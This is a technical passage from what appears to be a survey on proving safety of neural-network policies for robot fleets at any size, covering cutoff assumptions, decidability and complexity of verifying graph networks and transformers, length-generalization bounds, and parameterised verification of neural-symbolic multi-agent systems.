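Another remedy is to give the network only the results of comparisons, such as whether one position comes before another. Mohsenvand proved that replacing the original numbers with others in the same order then cannot change the network's answers. In a test of 41 such models, none of 5,303,808 answers changed. A network that received the numbers directly changed up to 636 of 2,048 answers on a shortest-path task. For depth-first search, a standard way to explore a graph, networks that compared positions were right on every test graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes. An otherwise identical design that used position codes was right on every 64-node graph but not on every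 128-node graph.

### The local state must be finite and small

A robot in the original bay has three local states. A recurrent network with 16 memory units, each stored as a 32-bit number, can have up to 2⁵¹² hidden states, or about 10¹⁵⁴. This number is finite, so a cutoff theorem may still apply, but a cutoff of b + 2 robots for b local states would require checking a system of more than 10¹⁵⁴ robots.

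A language-model agent that adds each observation to its context has no fixed limit on the size of its state. Even limiting the context to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 leaves about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible contexts. With unlimited precision, a single number could hold a Turing machine's whole tape, which makes safety questions undecidable.

Real-valued memory can also make a network less accurate on larger inputs, which often require more passes through the same layers, because small errors accumulate from one pass to the next. Mohsenvand took shortest-path networks trained on graphs at most 15 roads deep and tested them on a map of 250 towns up to 63 roads from the start. After 71 passes, three networks that carried real numbers between passes gave the correct preceding town for 58, 27 and 137 of the 250 towns. Three networks that rebuilt their state from yes-or-no bits at every pass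 were correct for all 250. The comparison is not entirely even, because the second design added up route lengths with a programmed rule instead of a learned one.

Bits can also make a proof possible. In another of Mohsenvand's experiments, a language model read statements about who is whose parent, and a small trained network determined whether one person was another's ancestor. This network kept three bits for each pair of names mentioned and could switch bits on but never off, so a finite table described it completely. Two finite checks of the table cover inputs of every size:

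- For the answer "no", every input with that answer maps onto one small template, and any bit that comes on in the input also comes on in the template. If the network answers "no" on the template, it does so on all these inputs.
- For the answer "yes", the network must give that answer on a chain of parent statements of any length. Additional statements can only switch on more bits, so they cannot reverse the answer.

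All 23 networks that had learned the task passed both checks. The proof assumes that the language model reads each statement correctly and that nobody is their own ancestor. The proof shows that a trained network can be certified for every problem size, though this network answers questions rather than controlling agents.

Rounding can also make attention easier to analyse. Izzo and colleagues consider a network that multiplies its attention scores by ln n, where n is the input length, and rounds values at or below 2⁻ᵖ to zero. They show that a one-layer network of this kind averages only the entries with the top score once n reaches 2^(p/γ), where γ is the smallest nonzero gap between possible scores. For p = 8 and γ = 1, that length is 256.

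### The network must be able to represent a correct policy

A robot that never enters the bay is safe at every n, so a network can easily represent a safe policy. Representing a safe policy that also completes the task is harder, and if no choice of weights can express one, training cannot find it.

Standard message-passing networks can distinguish two situations only if some formula of C₂, first-order logic with two variables and counting, distinguishes them. A C₂ formula can express that at least five blocks are on the table, and it can reuse its variables, but it can refer to only two objects at a time. For example, six identical robots that each exchange messages with two neighbours may form one ring of six or two rings of three. Every robot receives the same messages in both cases, so no weights can make the network act differently. If a move is safe only in the single ring, the network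 must either forbid it in both cases or allow it in both.

This limit affects ordinary planning problems. In Logistics, where trucks and planes carry packages between cities, a policy needs to recognize when a package is already in its destination city. It must follow one chain of relations from the package through its current location to a city, follow another through its goal location, and check that both end at the same city. But a formula with two variables can no longer refer to the package once it reaches the first city.

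As the theory predicted, the networks in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2021) learned optimal general policies in domains where C₂ features were enough, but not in domains that required three variables. What such networks can learn also depends on how the problem is described. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2024) points out that they can learn to cross a grid with obstacles if each cell is an object, but not if the description uses separate objects for rows and columns.

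Some graph networks cannot even distinguish all the states that C₂ can. *Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C₂ Features for Planning* (Chen, 2025) gives an example with two objects, a and b, and the goal of linking each to the other. In one state, each object is linked only to itself, so reaching the goal takes two actions. In the other, the goal is already true. The relational network from the 2021 work computes identical messages for both states. Chen trained it on only these two states, with 2 and 0 as the correct answers, and in 10,000 steps its error never fell below what it would get by answering 1 for both. Treating objects as nodes and relations as labelled edges in both directions largely fixes this problem, if every relation involves at most two objects.

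A network can go beyond C₂ to the power of three-variable logic by storing a vector for every triplet of objects, but for n objects this takes memory proportional to n³ and time proportional to n⁴. With 100 objects, it must store a million vectors. The 2024 design by Ståhlberg and colleagues stores vectors only for pairs and limits which third objects can connect them. This keeps memory quadratic and still captures the three-variable features that several domains need.

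*Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) reduces the demand on the network instead. A limited search looks several actions ahead, and the network chooses among the states the search finds, so the network never has to represent the steps in between. The resulting policies solved every test problem in Logistics and in Grid, another domain beyond C₂. In Satellite and Rovers, which are also beyond C₂, they solved 88 of 90 and 67 of 90 problems respectively. The Blocksworld policy was trained on problems with at most 20 blocks and solved all 90 test problems, which had up to 488 blocks. These test results are impressive, but they do not prove that the policy works for larger numbers of blocks.

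In *Prompt, Prove, Patch*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues avoid the limit by having a language model write rules. Their feature language can chain relations and follow them over any distance, and it cannot name a task's particular objects. In 14 of 15 domains, the resulting policy also solved every held-out test task, but the formal proof covers only the training tasks.

Networks that store vectors for pairs also have limits. Mohsenvand considered sets of parity equations, each requiring either an odd or an even number of its three variables to be true. No network of this type that ignores positions can tell solvable sets from unsolvable ones at every size. The same kind of network did learn 2-SAT, where each condition involves two variables. After training on at most 16 variables, it missed only one 500-variable test instance across three training runs.

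### The template must stay fixed

Cutoffs and invariants apply to a single policy that all agents share. *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two ways of moving a policy trained in a team of four to other team sizes. Copying it unchanged to every agent caused no substantial loss of performance in teams of three and five. Continuing to train from the old weights at the new size took up to 90% fewer training episodes than starting from scratch. One certificate could cover all the teams that use the copied policy, but retraining produces a new policy at each size, and each one needs its own proof.

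Learning after deployment causes more problems. Suppose the robots start with the exact sum and a threshold of 0.5, and each keeps adjusting its threshold to reduce waiting. The robots are then no longer copies of one another, and if one robot's threshold rises above 1, it will drive in beside an occupant.

A verifier could treat the learning procedure as the template and the weights as part of the local state, but a network with 146,552 weights, the size of one of Mohsenvand's, would then add about 4.7 million bits to that state at 32 bits per weight. If agents have memory but don't learn, the template stays the same, but the memory also enlarges the local state and gives agents a way to copy one another's misbehaviour.

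The straightforward fix is to freeze the policy's weights and limit its memory. If the policy must keep learning, the operator can check each update before using it, or allow only updates that preserve a proved condition, such as never entering while a flag is 1.

| Assumption | Methods that need it | How a network breaks it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule does not drift with n | Cutoffs, invariants for every size, general plans | Averages and attention dilute one robot's flag | Maximum, exact sum, scores scaled by ln n, direct comparisons |
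| Newcomers do not affect the others' choices | Cutoffs, backward search with counters | Idle robots change an average | Maximum over flags, sum with f(0) = 0 |
| Agents are interchangeable | Cutoffs, counter abstraction, invariants generalized by symmetry | Names, position codes, individual prompts | Inputs treated as sets, repeating codes, a fixed number of roles |
| Local state is finite and small | Cutoffs, counter abstraction | Real-valued memory, growing context | A few bits, rebuilt at each pass |
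| The policy class contains a correct policy | General plans | Message passing cannot go beyond C₂ | Vectors for pairs, lookahead, richer features |
| The template stays fixed | All three | Retraining for each size, learning after deployment | Frozen weights, or a new check after each update |

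## What can be proved about a network on inputs of any size

Each repair in the previous section removes one way a network can fail at larger sizes, but none proves that a particular trained network has no other faults. Ideally, a program would read the network's weights and either prove that no input of any size leads to a forbidden output or find an input that does. Whether such a program can exist depends mainly on how precisely the network calculates and how far information travels inside it.

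The results below concern one decision at a time. Showing that every step preserves an inductive invariant only requires examining single steps, and this is the part of a safety proof that a network makes difficult.

### Graph networks with exact arithmetic

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, studied networks in which each layer adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours and passes the sum, together with the node's own vector, through a small network of max(0, z) units. A graph classifier then adds up the final vectors of all nodes and computes one answer for the whole graph. They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such classifier, whether there is a graph of any size for which it outputs 0.

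The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle with tiles that each have one word on top and another below. The task is to lay tiles in a row, repeating them as needed, so that the top and bottom rows spell the same word. Suppose the tiles are aab over aa, b over abb, and ba over bb. Laying them in the order 1, 3, 1, 2 spells aabbaaabb in both rows. No algorithm can determine, for every set of tiles, whether a solution exists.

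Sälzer and Lange represent a solution as a graph. One chain of nodes holds the letters of the top row, another holds those of the bottom row, and edges between the chains mark where each tile begins. With some auxiliary nodes and labels, each node can check from its own label and its neighbours' labels whether its part of the solution is correct. The network turns each check into a penalty. For the condition x ≤ m, for example, the penalty is

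max(0, max(0, x − m) − max(0, x − m − 1)),

which is 0 up to m, rises to 1 at m + 1 and stays there. Penalties are never negative, so they cannot cancel, and their total is 0 only if every node passes every check. The classifier can therefore output 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

More can be proved about a node classifier, which makes a decision for one node, such as one robot. After k layers, the decision depends only on nodes at most k edges away. Unrolling this region into a tree of depth k does not change the decision, and if no node has more than d neighbours, the tree can have only finitely many shapes. For each shape, the graph network becomes an ordinary network with a fixed number of inputs, and existing solvers can determine whether any labels make it produce the forbidden output. If no labels do so for any shape, the graph network cannot produce that output on any graph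 within the neighbour limit, whatever its size.

The trees serve the same purpose as the small fleets in a cutoff proof, but they can be large. With three neighbours per node, a tree has at most 10 nodes for a two-layer network and up to 3,070 for a ten-layer one. The limit on neighbours may suit robots that communicate only with the few nearest ones, but not a fleet with a central dispatcher. Sälzer and Lange point out that verification of node classifiers becomes impossible again if the input specification can require one node to be connected to all the others, because that node can collect the penalties from all of them.

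### What the decidable cases cost

A decidable question can still be too hard to answer in practice. Sälzer (2026), in *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard*, settled the complexity of the case with a limited number of neighbours, using a proof idea from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The problem is NEXPTIME-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every instance of it in polynomial time, even if each node has at most three neighbours.

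The proof shows how much a small network can check when a single input number can hold a Turing machine's whole tape. Sälzer arranges nodes in a binary tree and gives each node two snapshots of a computation:

1. Each leaf checks that its two snapshots are one step apart.
2. Each node above the leaves checks that its left child's computation ends where its right child's begins, and that its own snapshots are the start of the first and the end of the second.
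3. Nodes pass any errors towards the root, which accepts only if the total error is zero.

A tree with 30 levels covers more than a billion steps of computation, and the network can check it in about 30 rounds of messages. So deciding whether any graph makes the root accept means deciding whether a very long computation can succeed.

Real hardware stores each value in a fixed number of bits, and *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) assumes the same. Its example is a graph neural network that looks for bots in a social network, where the property to prove is that any account sending at least 100 messages a minute gets a bot score of at least 0.6, whatever the rest of the social network looks like. An algorithm can decide such properties using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the graph neural network, although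 the time may still grow exponentially.

Fixed precision helps because it limits how many neighbours can matter. If a node adds up its neighbours' 8-bit values one at a time, the running total has at most 256 possible values, so with 256 or more neighbours it must repeat one. We can delete the neighbours added between the two occurrences without changing the result. A real network keeps several totals in each layer, and we must track them all together. With 16 totals there are 256¹⁶ combinations, so the limit is finite but enormous, at about 10³⁸.

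Many networks also give each node a summary of the whole graph, called a global readout. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* that verifying these networks with fixed precision remains decidable but becomes NEXPTIME-complete. If the user also limits the number of nodes, the problem becomes NP-complete, like many scheduling problems that solvers often handle well, but the guarantee no longer covers every size.

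The table combines these results with others that Sälzer reports. Its third and fourth rows differ only in whether each unit's output has an upper limit of 1.

| Numbers | Information each decision uses | Is the question decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Sum over the whole graph | No |
| Exact | Nearby nodes, limited number of neighbours | Yes, NEXPTIME-complete |
| Exact, labels from a finite list | Nearby nodes, any number of neighbours | No |
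| The same, with unit outputs capped at 1 | Nearby nodes, any number of neighbours | Yes, PSPACE-complete |
| Fixed precision | Nearby nodes, any number of neighbours | Yes, PSPACE-complete |
| Fixed precision | Nearby nodes and a global readout | Yes, NEXPTIME-complete |

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest ones that a computer can solve with polynomial memory.

Low precision need not make a network much worse at its task. Chernobrovkin and colleagues found that graph networks trained on protein interactions kept their accuracy down to 6 bits and became clearly worse only below that. However, their software rounded the weights but kept intermediate results as ordinary floating-point numbers between operations, so the experiment did not test the fully rounded networks that the theorem covers.

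### Transformers that can count

For transformers, the size n is the length of the input string. Researchers often study transformers through C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count the positions so far that satisfy a condition and compare weighted sums of these counts. For example, suppose a charging robot's input is a log in which e means that a robot entered the bay, x that one left, and w that one started waiting. The bay is occupied when the number of e's minus the number of x's is 1, and a C-RASP program can express this condition directly.

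Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no algorithm can determine whether a given C-RASP program accepts any string at all. Their proof translates equations into strings. It is impossible to decide in general whether a system of equations of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z has a solution in whole numbers. Each variable's value becomes the number of times a letter occurs. Constants and sums are then easy to check by counting, but products need a trick. The string for 3 · 2 = 6 is

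xxx zzzy ZZZY zzzy ZZZY

without the spaces. It has three x's, two y's and six z's. The capital letters let the program check that every block has the right length. At each y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's, and at each Y, the numbers of z's and Z's must be equal. The program then joins the strings for all the equations and checks that each variable has the same value throughout. It accepts some string exactly when the equations have a solution.

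These programs need only two levels of counting. C-RASP programs accept the same sets of strings as transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention, where precision can grow with the logarithm of the input length. The translation between them preserves depth, so the result already applies to two-layer transformers.

Safety is the same kind of question. Suppose a policy must never choose "enter" while the log shows an occupied bay. We can build a program that accepts exactly the logs that show an occupied bay and lead the policy to choose "enter". The policy is safe at every length if and only if this program accepts no logs. Conversely, any C-RASP program becomes a policy if we read "accept" as a forbidden action. A general method for proving that such policies never take the forbidden action would therefore solve the equations above. The problem is undecidable, but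 this does not rule out a proof for a particular network.

It also means that no one can calculate how long the training examples have to be. Suppose a developer knows that some program of at most 1,000 symbols is correct, and finds a program within that limit that gives the right answer on every string up to length N. There are finitely many programs within the limit, and each wrong one makes its first mistake at some finite length, so if N is large enough, the developer's program must be correct at every length. But no algorithm can compute a large enough N from the size limit. If one could, we could test whether a program ever accepts by running it on all strings up to length N. If it rejected them all, it would match a program that rejects everything up to that length, so it would have to reject all longer strings too.

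The sufficient length therefore grows faster than any computable function of the program's size. Yang and colleagues explain that this does not contradict the bounds that Izzo, Nichani and Lee found for one- and two-layer transformers, because those bounds apply to networks whose outputs cannot change too abruptly.

### Rounding inside attention

If a transformer also rounds inside attention, it can count only up to some limit. Yang and colleagues show that a sufficient training length is then computable and grows exponentially with the size of the network. Such a network is equivalent to a formula built from statements of the form "at some earlier position, this was true". The formula can be exponentially larger than the network, but if the formula accepts at least one string, it accepts one whose length is polynomial in the formula's size.

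No better general bound is possible, because a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can accept exactly the strings that contain at least 2ᵖ a's. With 16 bits, it rejects every string shorter than 65,536 symbols. If "accept" means driving into an occupied bay, the network passes every test on shorter strings but fails once the input contains 65,536 a's, like the robots in the first section that ignored the lock when enough others were waiting.

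Testing every string up to an exponential length would take a doubly exponential number of tests. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reduce the number to an exponential one. They describe long repetitive strings in a compressed form, such as "a repeated 65,536 times", and show that it is enough to test the strings with short descriptions.

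### Agreement on short strings

In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) give explicit formulas for the length C at which testing can stop. They prove that if two fixed-precision transformers produce the same outputs on every string up to length C, they produce the same outputs on every string. If one is a reference network that implements a known safe rule and the other is the trained network, agreement up to length C proves that the trained network is safe too.

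The formulas use the number of layers L, the length D of the vectors, the length h of the part of each vector that one attention head handles, the number |F| of values the arithmetic can represent, and the number s of different input symbols. A dash marks the reference network's values. C is the smaller of

C₀ = r · (L·D·|F|^(h+1) + L′·D′·|F|^(h′+1)) + 1

and

C₁ = (rL + s)! / ((rL)! · s!),

where L is at least as large as L′. The constant r is one more than the largest number of copies of any positive value that a sum can contain before it overflows.

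The proof follows both networks through the string one symbol at a time. Each attention head attends only to earlier positions, and the model has no position codes, so the head's output depends on the current symbol and on how often each combination of key and value has occurred so far. (Keys determine how much attention a position receives, and values are what it contributes.) Once a combination has occurred r times, further occurrences make no difference, so the proof need only count up to r, and these counts never decrease.

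A finite automaton can therefore track everything that affects whether the two networks have disagreed yet. It can stay in a state but can never return to one it has left. Henry and colleagues get C₀ by counting how many times the state can change. Each head has h·|F|^(h+1) combinations to count, and each count can rise at most r times. Summing over all heads and layers gives r·L·D·|F|^(h+1) for one network. The extra 1 is the final step into disagreement. C₁ comes from a different count, based on how deeply conditions such as "an earlier b that itself came after an a" can be nested.

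Suppose the two networks disagree on some string, and take the shortest such string. Every symbol in it must change the automaton's state, because deleting one that didn't would give a shorter string on which the networks still disagree. The string is therefore no longer than the longest possible chain of state changes, which is at most C. The argument resembles a cutoff proof in which we delete robots that make no difference to the run.

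### A numerical case

Suppose that a small transformer reads one flag per robot, 1 for charging and 0 otherwise, so that a string of n symbols describes a fleet of n robots. Its arithmetic has 16 values, the whole numbers from −6 to 7 and two infinities. Seven copies of the value 1 add up to 7, and an eighth causes an overflow, so r is 8. Both the trained network and the reference have two layers, vectors of length 4 and two heads, which makes h equal to 2. Then

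- C₀ = 8 · (2·4·16³ + 2·4·16³) + 1 = 524,289
- C₁ = 18! / (16! · 2!) = 153

Agreement on all fleets of up to 153 robots therefore proves agreement on fleets of every size. With ten input symbols instead of two, C₁ would be 5,311,735 and C₀ would be the better bound.

But there are about 2 × 10⁴⁶ strings of up to 153 flags, far too many to test. A program could explore the automaton's states instead, but each state records a separate count for every combination of key and value, so there can be exponentially many states too. For networks of practical size, C itself is very large. For two networks with 12 layers, vectors of length 768, heads of length 64 and 256 possible values (again whole numbers and two infinities), C₀ is about 10¹⁶³. With a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols, C₁ is larger still.

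Henry and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas predict how the required length grows but do not yet give realistic numbers for particular models. They also prove that any such bound must grow at least in proportion to the number of layers and the number of representable values. Coarser arithmetic is therefore one way to reduce the bound, although nobody has yet made it small enough to be practical for a realistic network.

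### What the model leaves out

The lemma covers a simplified transformer with no position codes and no layer normalization, a rescaling step that most transformers use. Each position attends only to strictly earlier ones. Sums inside attention must not depend on the order of addition and must overflow when they get too large. Ordinary floating-point sums can fail both conditions, because the order can change the result and repeatedly adding a small number may stop having any effect long before an overflow.

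Henry and colleagues can add heads that attend only to the last W positions, as a rough substitute for position codes. C₀ then grows by a factor of WL + 1, and C₁ no longer applies. Rotary position codes, which many language models use, are harder to include.

An automaton that never returns to an earlier state also cannot track a condition that keeps switching back and forth. In the log of e's, x's and w's, the bay can become occupied and free any number of times, with any number of w's in between. Tracking this correctly at every length requires returning to earlier states, which these transformers cannot do. They can apply the safe rule when they read current flags, but not when they must work out from a long log whether the bay is occupied. A C-RASP program can do both, but no algorithm can decide safety for every C-RASP program. Henry and colleagues leave open whether some class between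 these transformers and C-RASP has useful bounds.

### What random samples can establish

Since nobody can test every string up to length C, Henry and colleagues also ask what follows from testing a random sample. Suppose that all strings up to length K are equally likely, and that the trained network disagrees with the reference on at most a fraction ε of them. If

K ≥ s · (C + ln(1/ε) + √(ln²(1/ε) + 2C·ln(1/ε))),

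then the fraction stays below 3ε for strings up to any greater length. In the example with flags, C is 153 and s is 2, so for ε = 0.01 a length of 391 is enough. An error rate of at most 1% on strings up to that length guarantees less than 3% at every greater length.

This is because a random symbol has probability at least 1/s of moving the automaton out of any state it can still leave. After enough symbols, almost every string has brought the automaton to a state it can never leave, so longer strings add hardly any new disagreements.

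Longer training strings can also replace a huge number of short ones. If training strings are only just longer than C, the guarantee may require about sᶜ of them, because very few random strings of that length go through every possible change. Increasing the length from C to s·C reduces the required number by a factor of at least sᶜ/2. Longer training strings also greatly reduced the number of examples needed in experiments with ordinary 32-bit transformers on three families of tasks. The experiments tested each network on strings five times as long as its training strings.

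For safety, an average over random strings is a weak guarantee. A policy could follow the safe rule except when exactly one robot in a fleet of 21 or more is charging, and then let a second one in. Each random flag is 1 with probability one half, so two or more of the first 21 robots are nearly always charging. If we compare the outputs after every flag, as the lemma requires, this policy disagrees with the safe rule on only about 1 in 95,000 long random strings. But a real fleet of 21 or more normally has exactly one robot charging, and the policy then causes a collision. The theorem also has a version for other distributions with enough long strings, so a developer could sample realistic fleets, but could still miss a dangerous case that is rare among them.

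### A few small graphs that determine the whole algorithm

The proofs so far allow for every network of a given type, including very strange ones. In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) get a much stronger guarantee by choosing the architecture, training examples and training objective for one task.

The task is to carry out the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest routes from a starting point. Every node keeps an estimate of its distance from the start. The start's estimate is 0, and every other estimate begins larger than any possible route length. At each step, every node adds each neighbour's estimate to the length of the road between them and takes the smallest result as its new estimate. Each node also counts as its own neighbour, joined by a road of length 0, so its estimate never rises. After K steps,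 each node's estimate is the length of the shortest route from the start that uses at most K roads.

Nerem and colleagues use a graph network in which each node combines its neighbours' messages by taking the minimum, which matches this procedure. Their simplest version has one layer and five parameters. For a neighbour with estimate x, connected by a road of length y, it computes max(0, a·x + b·y + c). It takes the smallest of these values, m, and outputs max(0, w·m + d). The network carries out a Bellman–Ford step exactly if wa = 1, wb = 1 and wc + d = 0.

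Eight training graphs are enough to make this happen, four with a single road and four with two. If the network's error is below ε/20 at every node of these graphs, then at every node of every graph its output lies between

(1 − ε)·t − ε and (1 + ε)·t + ε,

where t is the correct result of one step. For ε = 0.1, training errors below 0.005 guarantee that when the correct result is 50, the output is between 44.9 and 55.1, even on a graph with a million nodes.

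This works because, with two max(0, z) units, the network can use only one of four linear formulas on any training graph. The eight graphs are enough to rule out the wrong formulas and keep the five parameters close to a correct solution. The network then applies the same parameters to every road in any other graph. Because it takes a minimum, a short route has the same effect however many neighbours a node has, so the rule does not change as the graph grows.

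### The theorem for larger networks

A wider and deeper network has many more parameters than a few small graphs can determine. The main theorem therefore uses a training objective that also penalizes complexity:

loss = average error + η · (number of parameters that are not zero).

Suppose the network has L layers, that each of the small networks inside them has m layers, and that L is at least K. Nerem and colleagues show that it can carry out K steps of Bellman–Ford with only mL + mK + K nonzero parameters. The training set consists of certain paths of K + 1 roads and three other small graphs, and it may include further examples. Let M be the number of nodes in all the training graphs that already have a finite distance or are the start. The theorem requires

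0 < ε < η < 1 / (2M(mL + mK + K)).

If the loss is within ε of its minimum, then on every graph each output is within a factor of 1 ± Mε of the correct result after K steps. For example, if K, L and m are all 2, so that ten nonzero parameters are enough, and M is 50, then η must be below 0.001. A loss within 0.0002 of the minimum then guarantees an error of at most 1% on graphs of any size.

The proof has four steps:

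1. Bellman–Ford fits the training graphs perfectly with mL + mK + K nonzero parameters.
2. A network with fewer cannot fit them well enough. On a graph with one road, every layer of the networks that update the nodes must have a nonzero parameter. Another training graph requires K layers that combine a node's estimate with the length of a road.
3. Each additional nonzero parameter raises the loss by η, which is more than ε. A network within ε of the minimum therefore has exactly the minimum number. With so few parameters, it reduces to K simple updates, each of which adds a multiple of the road length to a neighbour's value, takes the minimum and rescales it.
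4. The paths in the training set then keep these multiples close to their correct values.

The lowest possible loss, η(mL + mK + K), is known in advance. After training, anyone can therefore calculate the network's loss on the small graphs and check whether the guarantee applies, so the loss serves as a certificate for graphs of every size.

### From the theorem to a trained network

Ordinary training cannot minimize this loss directly, because it adjusts parameters by small amounts and the number of nonzero parameters (the L0 penalty) changes only in jumps. Nerem and colleagues instead used the L1 penalty, the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which also tends to push unnecessary parameters towards zero. The theorem does not guarantee that training with L1 will reach a low enough L0 loss, but they report that it did in their experiment with two layers, 64 hidden units and K = 2.

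They then tested the network on random graphs with an average of five roads per node. The table gives the average error for each graph size. The rows for six steps show the results of running the same two-step network three times in a row:

| Training | Steps | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| No penalty | 6 | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |
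| L1 penalty | 2 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| L1 penalty | 6 | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |

Without the penalty, the two-step errors do not grow with the graph either, so a test at these sizes alone would not show which network has a guarantee. The difference is much clearer when the networks run repeatedly.

The theorem covers graphs of every size but only a fixed number of steps. In a graph with 1,000 nodes, the shortest route may use 999 roads, so a two-step network would have to run 500 times. If each run can be off by 1%, the result after 500 runs is guaranteed only to be at most about 145 times the correct distance. Keeping the total error below 5% would require an error of about 0.01% per run. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic.

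The choice of architecture is a greater limitation. The network takes minimums because Bellman–Ford does, and the training answers come from running Bellman–Ford itself. Nerem and colleagues therefore show how to certify that a network has learned a known algorithm, which a programmer could have written directly. For a task such as driving through traffic, there may be no short algorithm to build into the architecture and no small set of examples that determines the answer. Nerem and colleagues suggest looking for similar results for other algorithms of this kind and for transformers.

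Where the theorem applies, it can support a safety guarantee. Suppose a robot may leave for a charging station only if its battery will last the journey. The network's output is at least 1 − Mε times the length of the shortest route with at most K roads. If the robot divides the output by 1 − Mε and leaves only when the result is within its range, then whenever it leaves, a short enough route exists, no matter how large the graph is. If K is too small, the network may miss a short enough route with more than K roads and the robot may stay when it could have left, but it will not set out for a station it cannot reach.

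## Any number of agents with neural perception

The results in the previous section concern one decision by one network. In a fleet, every agent makes a series of decisions, and each decision can change the other agents' situations. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) presents a method for proving properties of such fleets when every agent contains a trained network. The proofs cover any number of agents but only a fixed number of time steps.

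### A network that perceives and a rule that acts

The design of the agents comes from Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*. In their example, two aircraft each carry a neural network that warns of possible collisions. The network issues an advisory, and a programmed rule lists the accelerations the pilot may choose in response. Their method works only if the number of aircraft is known in advance.

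In the 2024 model, all agents are copies of one template. An agent's local state has two parts: a private state, such as its battery level, and a percept, which is the latest output of its network. The agents share an environment that has a state of its own. Each time step proceeds as follows:

1. A programmed rule turns each agent's local state into a set of allowed actions, and the agent takes any one of them. All agents act at the same time.
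2. Each agent's private state changes. The change depends on the agent's local state, its own action, the environment's action and the set of actions that all the agents took.
3. The environment's state changes too, and this change depends on the same set.
4. Each agent's network reads the agent's new private state, its old percept and the environment's new state, and produces a new percept.

The model is independent of n because agents in the second stage respond to the set of actions taken. If three robots brake and forty accelerate, the set is {brake, accelerate}, the same as if one robot did each. Akintunde and colleagues' agents respond to a list with one entry per agent, so a rule written for two aircraft does not apply to three. However, agents can't tell from a set how many others there are or which of them did what.

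The network's input therefore has the same length in every fleet, and no entry is an average or a total over the fleet. This avoids outputs that drift as n grows. The model can also describe a network that chooses actions directly. The percept is then the name of an action, and the rule allows only that action.

### The guarding game

Kouvaros and colleagues test the method on a game in which a colony needs guards. Every agent starts with 3 health points, can have at most 4, and dies at 0. At each step an agent either guards or rests:

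- Guarding costs 2 points.
- Resting gains 1 point if at least one agent guards.
- If nobody guards, every agent loses 3 points.

The network takes the agent's health as input and determines whether the agent volunteers to guard. Only volunteers can guard, but they may rest instead.

The researchers trained the network by deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network estimates the future reward of each action. Four agents played the game during training, all using the same network. The network has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and two outputs, the estimated values of resting and guarding.

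### One agent that stands for all the others

Each property is about a fixed number m of agents. For example, "any two agents are still alive after five steps" is about two. The method keeps m agents as they are and replaces the others with a single zero-one agent. For each local state, the zero-one agent records 1 if at least one of the replaced agents is in that state and 0 if none is.

In the guarding game, all the replaced agents start with 3 health points, so the record is {3}. If some of them guard and the others don't, the record becomes {1, 4}. If those with 4 points then divide again while those with 1 point rest, it becomes {2, 4}. The zero-one agent can keep dividing a group forever, because the record doesn't track how many agents are in it.

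If we describe agents by their health alone, only 31 records are possible, however large the colony is. Unlike the counters described earlier, the record does not need exact numbers, because the agents can't respond to them. But the number of possible records doubles with each additional local state, so the method needs a lot of computation for complicated templates.

### Why the replacement is exact

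One system simulates another if it can match every step of the other, with the named agents always agreeing on the facts that the property mentions. Kouvaros and colleagues prove three theorems about simulation:

- The abstract system, which consists of the m named agents, the zero-one agent and the environment, simulates every real system with at least m + 1 agents.
- For any number of steps b, some real system simulates the abstract system for b steps.
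- Every real system with at least m agents is simulated by all larger ones.

The first theorem holds because the zero-one agent can always record the states that the unnamed agents enter. The third holds because each additional agent can copy agent 1. Copying adds no new action to the set, so it changes nothing for the original agents.

The second theorem requires the real system to have enough agents to divide as often as the zero-one agent does. Suppose an agent never has more than a actions to choose from and aᵇ unnamed agents start together. They can divide into up to a groups of at least aᵇ⁻¹ agents each, and after b such divisions every group still has at least one member. A system with m + aᵇ agents is therefore always large enough, although a much smaller one may be enough. This theorem rules out false alarms, since some real population can do whatever the zero-one agent does.

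### Properties of every run and of some run

A universal property holds in every run, and an existential property holds in at least one. Safety properties, such as "no agent dies in the first five steps", are universal because they must hold whatever the agents choose to do.

If the abstract system satisfies a universal property, so does every system with at least m + 1 agents, because the abstract system can match all their runs. If it violates the property, some real population does too, and so does every larger one. The zero-one agent always stands for at least one agent, so the first theorem does not cover a system of exactly m agents. Kouvaros and colleagues therefore check that system separately.

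But their third theorem makes this second check redundant. If a system of m agents could violate the property, a system of m + 1 could violate it too, with the extra agent copying agent 1, so the check of the abstract system would already have failed.

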